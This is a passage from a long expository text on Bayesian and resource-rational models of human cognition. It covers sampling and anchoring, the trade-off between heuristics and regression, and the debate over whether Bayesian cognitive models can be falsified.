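Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this question into a general method for building models. They assume that the mind uses the best procedure available to it once the cost of running that procedure is included:

net value of a procedure = expected utility of the resulting action − expected cost of the computation

The cost is the value of the time and mental resources the person could have spent on something else. Suppose a careful method for choosing a phone contract saves $10 on average and takes 20 seconds, while a rough one saves $9 and takes 5 seconds. If a second is worth 10 cents, the careful method has a net value of $8 and the rough one $8.50. The person should use the rough method, even though it leads to worse choices on average.

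Lieder and Griffiths present resource-rational analysis as an extension of Anderson's rational analysis, which assumes as little as possible about the mind's limits. They list the basic operations the mind can perform and the resources each one uses, then derive the best procedure these operations allow.

People do not have to work out this trade-off for every decision, which would often take more computation than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly found good procedures already, but these processes are limited too. In 2018 Maria Otworowska and colleagues proved that finding a set of heuristics well suited to an environment is intractable in general. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's procedures to be perfect. In one set of planning tasks they review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time,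 and about 55% of their steps agreed with the best strategy.

### One and done

Vul and colleagues applied this reasoning to sampling, asking how many samples someone should draw from the posterior before choosing between two options. Suppose the better option has a 70% chance of being right. Someone who knows this will choose it every time and be right 70% of the time. Someone who draws a single sample is in effect probability matching and, as with the two lights, will be right only 58% of the time.

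With three samples, the majority favours the better option if all three or exactly two do, which has a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. The person is then right 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 of the time, or about 61%, which is only three percentage points more than with one sample.

Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $1, each choice takes 2 seconds to carry out, and the person can keep making similar choices for as long as they like. The best number of samples then depends on how long each sample takes.

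| Samples per choice | Right answers | Average gain per choice | Gain per minute if a sample takes 1 second | Gain per minute if a sample takes 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 cents | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 58% | 16 cents | $3.20 | $4.36 |
| 3 | 61% | 23 cents | $2.73 | $5.24 |
| 5 | 63% | 27 cents | $2.31 | $5.39 |
| 7 | 65% | 30 cents | $1.99 | $5.28 |

The best number of samples is one when sampling is slow and five when it is fast. When sampling is slow, the person does better to move on to the next choice than to take a second or third sample. Unlimited samples would raise accuracy to 70%, but the person would never make a choice.

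People usually don't know in advance how clear-cut a decision will be. Vul and colleagues therefore averaged over all possible probabilities and found that one sample is best as long as the action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. They speculate that a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks, in which a trial lasts a few seconds and imagining one possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds. If mistakes carry no penalty and a sample takes as long as the action, guessing without sampling is best. When each takes one second, someone who guesses can make 100 choices in 100 seconds and get about 50 right, while someone who takes one sample per choice has time for only 50 choices.

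Some evidence suggests that individuals rely on very few samples. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which Noah Goodman and others reanalysed the answers of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. The share of people who put each new object in a category almost exactly matched the probability given by a Bayesian model, which averaged over all the rules that might define the categories. But each person's answers for seven test objects were consistent with adopting one or a few rules and keeping to them. A group's answers can therefore match the Bayesian model even if no member averages over all the rules.

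Repeated guesses help show whether people are sampling or have fixed opinions. When people estimate the same quantity twice, their errors are less alike if more time passes between the guesses or if they have poor working memory. A fixed opinion would not produce these differences, so both results suggest that people reuse samples they can remember.

Vul and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier studies of probability matching and used people's choices to estimate how many samples they took. The estimate was higher in studies where matching cost people more money (a correlation of 0.61). This would follow if time has a fixed value elsewhere, because going from one sample to three is worth about 7 cents when $1 is at stake and about $67 when $1,000 is, while the value of the extra second or two stays the same. It doesn't follow from the calculation in the table, where multiplying all the payoffs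 by ten would multiply every figure by ten and leave the best number of samples unchanged.

Deciding from a single sample is dangerous when a rare outcome would be disastrous. In Russian roulette, someone who imagines one spin of the cylinder has a five in six chance of imagining an empty chamber. Vul and colleagues suggest that people deliberately oversample high-stakes outcomes, which would also explain why extreme events come to mind so easily. They do not claim that all decisions rest on a few samples. Many perceptual and motor tasks seem closer to the full Bayesian calculation, and the courtyard experiment with the thrown ball ruled out a model in which people average a few samples. People also tend to take too long over perceptual decisions, the opposite of deciding after one sample.

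The analysis answers only part of the intractability objection, because it shows that a decision may need very few samples but assumes that each one comes from the exact posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that a single sample may take a lot of calculation and is probably slow to produce. In the wedding guests example, one sample would be a complete solution to the puzzle.

### Anchoring as sampling stopped early

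Common sampling methods avoid this difficulty by starting from any guess and repeatedly proposing small changes, which they accept or reject at random in a way that favours more probable answers. If the process runs long enough, it visits each answer in proportion to its posterior probability, but its early answers are still close to the starting guess.

This resembles the bias that Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. In 1974 they reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. They suggested that people start from the number and adjust too little.

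Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues proposed that people stop adjusting a starting guess, or anchor, when another adjustment is no longer worth the effort. Suppose the anchor is typically 20 points off and each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining error, on average. The error after n adjustments is then 20 × 0.9^n. If an adjustment is worth making only when it removes at least half a point, a person should make 14 of them, which leaves about 4.6 points of error. If each adjustment takes twice the effort, it must remove at least one point, so the person should stop after seven, with about 9.6 points of error left. A person who cannot tell how far off the anchor is will make the same number of adjustments however far off it is, so more distant anchors will leave larger errors.

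In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately. People adjusted their first guess less when time cost more, and adjusted it more when errors cost more, whether they had produced the guess themselves or received it from the experimenters. This is good evidence that people trade accuracy against time, because the researchers set the costs. It is weaker evidence that they make the best possible trade-off, since many imperfect rules would produce the same pattern. The theory also takes the starting point as given, so it does not explain why anyone would begin with a number from a wheel of fortune.

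### Two costs with opposite effects

Thinking may have costs other than time. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, studied an imaginary observer who watches a coin and estimates its probability of landing heads. After each flip, the observer adopts the belief that minimises

distance from the Bayesian posterior + λ × cost of the belief

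where a belief is a whole probability distribution over the coin's possible biases, and λ sets how much the cost matters. At λ = 0 the observer is perfectly Bayesian.

The first version has a precision cost. A narrow distribution is expensive, on the assumption that the brain needs more neurons or more spikes to represent something finely. The solution is to raise the Bayesian posterior to the power 1/(1 + λ) at every step, which flattens it. In the log-odds equation, this gives the prior and the evidence the same weight of 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.91 when λ is 0.1. As with base-rate neglect, old evidence keeps losing influence, and here even an endless sequence never counts for more than ten fresh flips. The observer forgets, although nobody built forgetting into the model. If the true probability of heads is p, the average estimate in the long run is

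(p + λ) / (1 + 2λ)

which is always closer to 50% than p is, unless the coin is fair.

The second version has an unpredictability cost, which penalizes the belief that the world is hard to predict. The observer therefore avoids concluding that a coin is nearly fair, which pushes estimates in the other direction.

| | Precision cost | Unpredictability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run estimate for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time (λ = 0.5) | 55% on average | 68% |
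| Variability after many flips | Keeps changing with the latest flips | Settles on a single wrong value |
| Does the order of the flips matter? | Yes | No, only the totals |
| Fair coin with a strong cost (λ above 1) | Changes its mind about the favoured side every two flips on average | Favours the same side for about 82% of the experiment on average |

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues did not fit either version to data, but they point to results that resemble the predictions of each. People often treat small stated probabilities as larger than they are, as a precision cost predicts. They tend to underestimate the probability of rare events that they learn about from experience, as an unpredictability cost predicts. Most experiments on this kind of learning used a fair coin or its equivalent, so they cannot show how the bias changes with the true probability.

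An observer who wrongly suspects that the coin changes over time would also forget old flips, and the crab-catching experiment has the same ambiguity. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues see an advantage in the cost-based explanation because λ can stay fixed when the experiment changes, while a theorist who relies on mistaken beliefs has to specify how those beliefs would change.

### When ignoring information helps

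In all these models, shortcuts save effort but lose accuracy. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton disputed this in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), arguing that a heuristic that ignores information can predict better than a method that uses all of it, even when thinking takes no effort.

Their argument rests on a standard result in statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

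Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one set of data to another. Suppose a new café will serve 100 customers a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and a rule of thumb puts the figure for such cafés at 90. After four days, the owner wants to estimate the long-run average. The rule of thumb is 10 too low, so its squared error is 100. The average of the four days has no bias, but its variance, and therefore its expected squared error, is 900/4, or 225. With fewer than nine days of records, the owner would do better on average to ignore them and use the rule of thumb.

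The heuristics in this research programme are usually rules for choosing between two options, such as which of two cities has more people. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city (a university, a top football team, an airport), all weighted equally. Take-the-best goes through the cues in order, starting with the most reliable, and uses the first one that differs between the cities. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these rules with multiple regression, which estimates a separate weight for every cue, on 20 real data sets. Regression fitted the training data best, with 77% correct against 75% for take-the-best and 73% for tallying. On new cases, take-the-best scored 71%, tallying 69% and regression 68%.

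Some parts of these heuristics, such as the order of the cues, must still be learned from examples. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, showed mathematically and on real data that a few examples are enough for substantial progress. This matters because the heuristics' advantage over regression is largest when data are scarce.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love gave these results a Bayesian interpretation in 2018. They started with a regression whose prior favours small weights and assumes that the direction of each cue is known. As the prior gets stronger, the data have less influence and the weights become equally small. The model chooses the city with the higher total, so equal weights give the same choices as tallying. A different prior, about how the cues are related, leads to take-the-best. Ordinary regression and the heuristics are then opposite ends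 of a range of Bayesian models, from no prior knowledge to an infinitely strong prior.

In all of Parpart and colleagues' simulations, models between the two extremes predicted best. If the café owner gives the four days' average a weight of 0.31 and the rule of thumb a weight of 0.69, the squared error is about 69, lower than with either alone. Parpart and colleagues concluded that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions suit the environment, and that ignoring information is never the best policy if computation takes no time or effort.

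This is a strong answer to the claim that less information is better in itself. But computation takes people time and effort, and someone who uses an intermediate model also has to decide how strong the prior should be. Given that extra work, a heuristic that is nearly as accurate may be the resource-rational choice. Some evidence suggests that people's strategies depend on the cost of information. In experiments Arndt Bröder published in 2000, more people used take-the-best when they had to pay for each piece of information. Lieder and Griffiths also describe a computer search for resource-rational strategies that found a heuristic nobody had proposed. A person using it checks each gamble's payoff in the most likely case and takes the first one that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this heuristic in the situations for which it is best, when the stakes are low and one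 outcome is much more likely than the others.

### Whether costs can explain any error

Critics of Bayesian models complain that a theorist can choose a prior to fit any behaviour, and a theorist who can also choose the limits on computation has even more freedom. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that nothing restricts which limits a theorist can assume. Models of decision-making assume that time is scarce, models of reasoning assume that people can consider only a few variables, and models of language assume that speaking takes effort. Bates and colleagues suggested expressing every limit as a channel capacity, the amount of information a system can transmit.

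Lieder and Griffiths replied that this would suit limits on how the mind represents things but not limits on how much it can compute. They want researchers to measure limits independently, for example with tests of memory or processing speed. Where that isn't possible, they think a model should have to predict results it was not designed to explain. They admit that researchers often estimate the costs of computation from the same behaviour the model is meant to explain, which makes the models hard to refute in practice.

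The objection is right about cost in general. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues started from two plausible costs and derived opposite biases, so saying that a bias "reflects cognitive costs" rules out very little. A specific cost is easier to disprove. If someone's average estimate for a 60% coin is 58%, λ must be 0.1 under the precision cost. The same value then predicts an average of 83% for a 90% coin and a memory worth ten flips for both coins, and any of these predictions could fail. The anchoring experiments are a better test because the researchers changed the costs and observed the effects. Explanations that infer an unmeasured cost from a single bias have not passed any such test.

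### Whether an approximate Bayesian is still Bayesian

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), the philosopher Arnon Levy argues that even if models with shortcuts described people perfectly, they could not show that people reason as Bayes' rule requires. Philosophers who treat the rule as a standard of rational belief mean exact conformity to it, which a mind that takes shortcuts does not achieve.

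Levy's main example is how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In a well-known model by Peter Battaglia and colleagues, people run a rough mental simulation of the blocks a few times, with some uncertainty about where each block is, and count how often the tower collapses. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found in 2020 that people commit the conjunction fallacy in this kind of task, even though the model seems to vindicate human reasoning. People may judge the tower more likely to fall with the red blocks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Defenders of the model responded that people simulate only part of the scene to save effort. Levy argues that this may explain why people commit the fallacy, but that their reasoning is still fallacious.

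Levy objects to describing people as at least approximately Bayesian, arguing that a method normally counts as an approximation because someone deliberately uses it as a substitute that takes less computation, or because it comes very close to the right answer. Unlike a physicist's simulation, which is run thousands of times and meets both conditions, the few simulations the mind runs usually meet neither. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had made a similar distinction in their reply to the study of everyday predictions. They would have regarded 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account, but they considered two samples a different theory.

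Whether a few samples come close to exact inference depends on what the person uses them for. If every probability is equally likely to come up, someone who chooses between two options from one sample is right 67% of the time on average, modestly worse than the 75% for someone who knows the full posterior. But if the same person has to state a probability, one sample allows only 0% or 100%, which is far too coarse without a correction like the one in the Bayesian sampler. Levy's criticism is therefore more damaging to claims about people's degrees of belief than to claims about their choices.

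Calling people "approximately Bayesian" can also be meaningful even if their answers are far from the posterior. If people use a process that would eventually reach the posterior, their errors should shrink with more time or a stronger incentive, whereas errors from a fixed heuristic should stay the same however long they think. The anchoring experiments fit the first prediction. Levy could accept this and still deny that people who stop early are rational in the philosophers' sense.

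Another answer is to change the standard and call people rational if they make the best use of limited resources. Levy objects that this is a different kind of rationality. Bayes' rule concerns what to believe given the evidence, while resource rationality concerns how to get the most of what one wants, and a belief can be useful without being well supported. He doesn't object to using resource rationality to describe the mind, but thinks that those who offer it as a replacement standard are answering a different question.

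Lieder and Griffiths partly agree. In their reply to critics, they wrote that "proving people to be rational has never been the goal", and that assuming people make the best use of their resources is only a way to generate hypotheses. But they had also called resource rationality a more realistic normative standard, and suggested redefining cognitive biases as departures from it. Levy's objection applies to that proposal. A doctor short of time may be right to stop thinking early, but the resulting estimate of the patient's risk is still wrong, and the error matters to the patient.

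In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference and finds problems with all of them. If none of them works, researchers need another justification for their method of starting from the ideal solution and adding shortcuts until the model fits. One possible justification is that this method has produced successful new predictions, such as how time costs affect anchoring.

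Xue and Rahnev (2026) want researchers to test directly what they call the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, that the mind's procedures use Bayes' rule. They argue that if it failed repeatedly in many areas, Bayesian models could still help explain why people behave as they do. The models would describe the problem and its ideal solution abstractly, but researchers would have to look elsewhere for the procedure that people follow.

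## Whether Bayesian models can be refuted

Under Xue and Rahnev's proposal, Bayesian models are useful even if nobody's mind applies Bayes' rule, which makes it less clear what evidence could count against the models. When people's answers disagree with a model, the theorist can either drop it or decide that people had a different prior or goal than the experimenter assumed. Critics say the second option is always available, so the models are unfalsifiable, meaning no result could count against them. The main exchanges took place between 2011 and 2015.

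### The goalkeeper's jump

Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick save more shots if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. In 2009 Michael Bar-Eli, Ofer Azar and Yotam Lurie suggested that jumping early is rational because goalkeepers care about more than preventing goals. Letting in a goal feels worse after standing still than after diving, because a dive at least looks like an effort.

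Suppose, to use invented numbers, that waiting saves 30% of penalties and jumping saves 15%. If every goal counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.70 for waiting and 0.85 for jumping, so jumping is an error. If a goal counts as a loss of 1.25 when the goalkeeper has stood still, the expected loss for waiting rises to 0.875 and jumping becomes the best choice. A different prior can have the same effect. A goalkeeper who believes that waiting saves only 10% of penalties should jump even if every goal counts equally.

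| Goalkeeper's prior probability that waiting will save the shot | Every goal costs 1 | A goal costs 1.25 after standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Jumping is an error | Jumping is optimal |
| 10% | Jumping is optimal | Jumping is optimal |

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), the psychologists Bowers and Davis find the explanation reasonable but don't think it supports the claim that people are optimal. If goalkeepers had waited, theorists would have called that optimal too, by assuming the ordinary goal of stopping the ball.

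Researchers can test the explanation once the extra loss has a definite value. If that value is 1.25, a goalkeeper who knows the true odds should wait whenever waiting saves more than 32% of shots. If the loss comes from how the jump looks to others, goalkeepers should wait more often when they train with nobody watching.

### Models without mechanisms

Matt Jones and Bradley Love started the dispute in 2011 by criticising what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behaviour from the task and the environment alone. They argued that most Bayesian models make little use of measurements of the environment or data on mental processes, and that many restate older theories about mechanisms in new terms.

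They also called Bayesian inference itself conceptually trivial, a kind of vote counting. When the rule is written in logarithms, each piece of evidence adds its log likelihood to each hypothesis's running total, and the hypothesis with the highest total wins. If that is all the rule does, most of the psychology must lie in which hypotheses people consider and how they represent them. A theorist who chooses these to fit the data leaves that psychology unexplained.

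Chater and colleagues replied that nobody actually held the view critics called Bayesian fundamentalism. They and others have said that most modellers expect to learn from mechanisms too, but think the best place to start is the problem people are solving.

Leaving out mechanisms also reduces the number of ways a model can fail. Griffiths and two colleagues accepted in 2008 that a theory of this kind is unlikely to predict that a response takes 450 milliseconds. Bowers and Davis point out that response times and the effects of brain damage are standard tests for other psychological models. They also object to Oaksford and Chater's suggestion that the error in a failed prediction about reasoning might come from the algorithm and not from the Bayesian theory. If so, the algorithm might equally be responsible for some of the theory's successes.

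### Assumptions fitted after the fact

Bowers and Davis's main complaint is that modellers adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the results. One of their examples is the illusion that faint patterns move more slowly than clear ones. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson modelled it in 2002 with a prior favouring slow speeds, but acknowledged having no direct evidence for that prior. They also added a function relating actual to perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis say the only justification given was that it improved the fit. Other researchers found that faint patterns can look faster at high speeds. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that their version of the model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds, but a prior chosen in this way only describes the illusion without explaining it.

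A second example is the card puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the E and the 7 could prove the rule false. Nearly everyone picks the E, but most people also pick the 2, and few pick the 7. This is the reasoning error that Oaksford and Chater reinterpreted in 1994.

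Oaksford and Chater treated the four cards as a sample from a larger deck. On their account, people want the cards that best distinguish the hypothesis that the rule holds from the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated. *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science* (Crupi and Calzavarini, 2023) gives typical figures for this explanation, with vowels making up 22% of the letters in the deck and even numbers 27% of the numbers. Suppose also that each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. The number behind the E is certain to be even if the rule holds, and has a 27% chance of being even if letters and numbers are unrelated. An odd number would therefore refute the rule, while an even one would raise its probability to 79%.

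Uncertainty can be measured in bits, with one bit for a fifty-fifty question. Turning over the E removes 0.53 bits on average. The same calculation for the other cards, and for a deck in which vowels and even numbers are common, gives these values:

| Card | 22% vowels, 27% even numbers | 70% vowels, 80% even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| K | 0.06 | 0.17 |

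If vowels and even numbers are rare, the cards rank in the order people prefer them. If both are common, the 7 is the best card and the 2 is the worst, so the usual choices are a serious mistake. The claim that people are rational here therefore depends entirely on the assumption of rarity.

Bowers and Davis collect three objections to the model. First, vowels and even numbers are not rare among the four cards on the table. Second, in a combined analysis of 65 experiments on a related task, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if … then" statement, the model fitted the results only if the two parts of the statement were fairly common. Third, every card removes some uncertainty, so the model does not explain why people don't turn over all four. Oaksford and Chater answered that people treat the statement as a conjecture in one task and an assertion in the other, and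 that the setting discourages them from choosing every card. These answers may be right, but Oaksford and Chater proposed them after the results were known.

Bowers and Davis also say that researchers seldom test Bayesian models against serious rivals. For instance, students in the study of everyday predictions might simply have known that people live to about 75, given that answer for younger men, and added a few years for men already past that age. Lewandowsky and colleagues did test the Bayesian account against the model based on two remembered cases, but Bowers and Davis call that model a straw man because Mozer and colleagues never meant it as a realistic theory.

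### Selected tasks and changing decision rules

In 2013 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the choice of tasks makes Bayesian models look more successful than they are. They discussed a model in which people simulate a tower of blocks to judge whether it will fall. In the model, people understand Newtonian physics correctly and make errors because they are uncertain where the blocks are. Its predictions closely matched people's judgments about towers, and its creators described intuitive physical judgment in general as a form of probabilistic inference over Newtonian principles.

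Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, whose tilt also depends on weight, distance and leverage. They added uncertainty about the positions of the weights, their masses, or both. For a wide range of arrangements, the model predicted that people would always be right. But children and many untrained adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot. With three equal weights 2 units from the pivot on one side and two weights 4 units away on the other, someone who only counts expects the beam to tip towards the three. It tips towards the two, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2.

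Although this result does not refute the model of towers, it refutes the broader claim unless people simulate towers but use a different method for beams. That is plausible, but a theory of intuitive physics would then have to specify in advance which problems people simulate.

Marcus and Davis's second charge is that decision rules change from study to study. In a 2012 experiment, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman asked people to bet on which of three objects a speaker meant by a single word. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits one. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so this speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the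 time, since "square" also fits two objects. If all the objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should put 60% on the blue square and 40% on the blue circle.

With this rule, the model fitted people's bets almost perfectly. But the standard rule in decision theory is to always choose the best option. A speaker who follows it always says "circle" for the blue circle, so a listener who hears "blue" should bet everything on the blue square. Marcus and Davis showed that with this rule the model fitted the bets badly, although Frank and Goodman had presented their results as evidence that speakers act rationally. They also thought the question had encouraged people who played the speaker to divide their answers, because it asked them to split $100 between the possible words. Marcus and Davis suspected that if asked directly what they would say, everyone would answer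 "circle".

Other models assumed that people report the most probable answer, or the median. Some of this variation is justified. The median is the best answer when the penalty for a miss grows in proportion to its size, and the most probable answer is best when only an exact hit counts. The variation is a problem when nothing about the task favours the rule that fits the data.

Marcus and Davis also challenged the study of film takings. Its priors came from public records, but its likelihood was based on the assumption that people are equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight*, for example, took $158 million of its $533 million in its first three days. A model that allowed for this would predict lower totals than the students gave. So even when the prior is measured, a model's fit can depend on an untested assumption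 about the likelihood.

### The defence

In 2012, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, which distinguishes a model from a framework. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific task, and an experiment can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and no experiment can refute it directly. The same is true of the germ theory of disease and the theory of natural selection. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, Griffiths and colleagues argue that scientists should judge a framework by whether its models keep predicting new results or keep needing repairs.

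They also denied that the aim is to show that people are optimal, which they said even the most fervent Bayesian does not believe. They compared a Bayesian model to aerodynamics, which explains why wings have their shape without describing a bird's muscles and bones. When behaviour resembles the best solution to a problem, the resemblance may explain why people behave that way. It also gives researchers a reason to look for a mechanism that could approximate the solution.

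Griffiths and colleagues argued that other models are just as flexible, but less visibly. The designer of a neural network chooses its structure, learning rule and training examples. For example, people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and their speed roughly follows the logarithm of a word's frequency. Network models typically build in a logarithm because it fits the data, whereas Dennis Norris's Bayesian model of reading derives the pattern by using each word's frequency as its prior.

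That example also illustrates the critics' point, because the model's first success followed from a principle but several later ones needed extra assumptions. Bowers and Davis note that people recognise words learned early in life faster, and that Norris allowed the prior to include this too. Later versions of the model explained the effect of briefly flashing a related word by a temporary change in the prior, and replaced the original method of comparing strings of letters.

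Griffiths and colleagues rejected the charge that nobody tests Bayesian models against rivals. Among other studies, they cited one of visual search that compared Bayesian models with seven non-Bayesian ones. They also cited a prediction that applies to any subject matter. If people learn and remember by Bayesian inference, information passed from person to person should gradually come to match their priors. Lewandowsky and colleagues relied on this principle when they used chains of questions to test what people know about life spans and films.

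Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, adds that a flexible model is not necessarily a vague one. Her example is Anderson's model of how people sort unlabelled objects into categories. After someone has sorted n objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n)

where c is an adjustable number between 0 and 1. After ten objects, this probability is 19% if c is 0.3 and 1% if c is 0.9. The model can produce many different results, but for any given c its predictions are definite enough to test. Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues compared it with other models of categorisation, and some of the others did better.

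Some Bayesian models leave researchers nothing to adjust. In one experiment that Hahn mentions, the task set the priors, and people judged where a body was likely to be from the reports of unreliable witnesses. Another example is the experiments with bookbags of poker chips. However researchers later explained people's cautious answers, those answers refuted the simple claim that people update correctly on the stated information.

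Goodman and colleagues answered Marcus and Davis in 2015. They too rejected the idea that probabilistic models are meant to prove people optimal, and they defended the proportional rule as a case of a standard formula for choice, McFadden's, with each value multiplied by an adjustable number, α. If a word's value is the logarithm of its specificity, α = 1 gives the proportional rule, and the speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" 67% of the time. This rises to 80% for α = 2 and 97% for α = 5, and as α grows the speaker comes close to choosing the best word every time. The proportional rule and the rule of always choosing the best word therefore differ only in α, which makes the proportional rule less arbitrary but leaves open why α should be 1. Marcus and Davis replied that the field was still looking for principles to settle such choices.

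### What the published papers claimed

Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, replied that the defenders were now claiming less than they had in print. Weiss and colleagues titled their article on speed "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", and Ernst and Banks's article on sight and touch also has "optimal" in its title. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded from their study that everyday judgments follow optimal statistical principles, though Griffiths and colleagues had named that study as one of the rare exceptions. Norris had written that his model's behaviour follows entirely from the assumption that readers approximate optimal decision makers.

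Bowers and Davis found similar claims about mechanisms. A 2011 review by Tenenbaum, Griffiths and others described work on "pushing Bayesian models down" to the levels of algorithm and brain. Bowers and Davis suspect that if Bayesian models only describe problems and their ideal solutions, saying so plainly would have caused much less excitement.

The two sides were closer on method. Bowers and Davis said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than other models. They said they had stressed the models' flexibility because Bayesians often advertise how few adjustable parts their models have. They agreed that a framework should be judged by how productive it is, but doubted that the Bayesian framework meets this standard because, in their view, it rarely leads to surprising solutions or to predictions that other models miss.

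### Making the models easier to refute

Both sides accept that a model should face independent tests, and the most direct test is to measure its assumptions separately from the behaviour it explains. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this for the reigns of pharaohs by asking a second group of students how long a typical reign lasted. If that group had given the correct figure, the explanation based on a mistaken prior would have failed. When Weiss and colleagues used a prior for slow speeds, nobody had yet made a comparable measurement of that prior.

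Another test is to keep an assumption fixed when the task changes. The assumption that vowels and even numbers are rare did badly on this test, since the related reasoning task required the opposite assumption. An experimenter could also show people a deck in which 70% of the letters are vowels and 80% of the numbers are even. If people understand the deck and want the most informative card, they should switch to the 7. Noor and Yang's 2026 model of distrust similarly requires a person's trust and alternative theory to stay the same from one signal to the next. In perception, Rahnev and Denison ask for new tests of every limitation a theorist adds.

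Researchers now compare Bayesian models with non-Bayesian ones more often than Bowers and Davis found in 2012, and the Bayesian model sometimes performs worse. Heuristic models fitted confidence ratings better than Bayesian models did, and a running average of past actions explained the choices of mice better than the Bayes-optimal prior did. In the search for tilted ellipses, the Bayesian rule with errors in the calculation performed best. Each comparison could have had the opposite result, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every Bayesian model is unfalsifiable.

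### Bayesian models without optimality

Sean Tauber, Danielle Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers proposed in 2017 that researchers separate two uses of Bayesian models. In one, the model is a standard of good reasoning, and a close match with people's behavior supports the claim that people are optimal. In the other, which they call descriptive, the model expresses a psychological theory and implies nothing about rationality. Researchers who use a model this way infer people's assumptions from the data. The model can include assumptions that no ideal reasoner would make, such as the conservatism that Tauber and colleagues built into one of theirs.

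Suppose someone sees four more red poker chips than blue drawn from a bag and says there is a 75% chance that it is the mostly red bag. They may have given the evidence about a third of its proper weight, or they may have used it correctly but started with a prior of only 9% for that bag. With eight more red chips than blue, a person who underweights the evidence in this way should say 90%, while a person with the low prior should say 99%. Varying the evidence therefore shows which description is better, though a good fit to either would not show that the person is rational.

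This approach avoids choosing a convenient prior to preserve the claim that behavior is optimal. But it also gives up the explanation Griffiths and colleagues value most, that people behave as they do because it is a good solution to their problem. It still requires new data, because a model with enough inferred assumptions can fit any single experiment.

Crupi and Calzavarini think the trouble comes from confusing two uses of rational analysis, the method of deriving ideal behaviour and revising the model when people behave differently. Rational analysis is a legitimate way to construct hypotheses. Researchers can assume that people are roughly Bayesian, revise their model until it accounts for what is already known, and then test it on something new. The mistake is to treat the model as supported before that test. When a Bayesian model and a rival both fit the data, some researchers prefer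 the Bayesian one because it portrays people as rational. In a 2003 study of how people generalise, Neville Sanjana and Tenenbaum reported that their model fitted only modestly better than its rivals, but considered its rational foundation more important.

According to Crupi and Calzavarini, this argument makes two mistakes. It gives a model adjusted to fit a result as much credit as one that predicted the result, and it treats a claim about how people ought to reason as evidence of how they do reason. Crupi and Calzavarini see a risk of the same mistakes in resource-rational analysis, where theorists can revise the assumed costs after seeing the data.

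They recommend a "critical" version of Bayesian cognitive science, in which researchers accept that some errors are real. Their example comes from Crupi's own work with Katya Tentori on the Linda problem. The description of Linda greatly raises the probability that she is a feminist, perhaps from 20% to 70%. It doesn't change the probability that she owns black shoes, which might be 90% either way. Tentori and Crupi proposed that people confuse how probable a statement is with how strongly the evidence supports it. If so, more people should commit the conjunction fallacy with "bank teller and feminist" than with "bank teller and owns black shoes".

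Most other theories predict the reverse, because adding a nearly certain detail hardly lowers the probability of the combination. The noise model, for instance, predicts that the fallacy is more frequent when the true probabilities of the single and combined statements are close together. The experiments supported Tentori and Crupi, who had used Bayesian mathematics to measure how strongly the description supports each statement and predicted a judgment that breaks the rules of probability.

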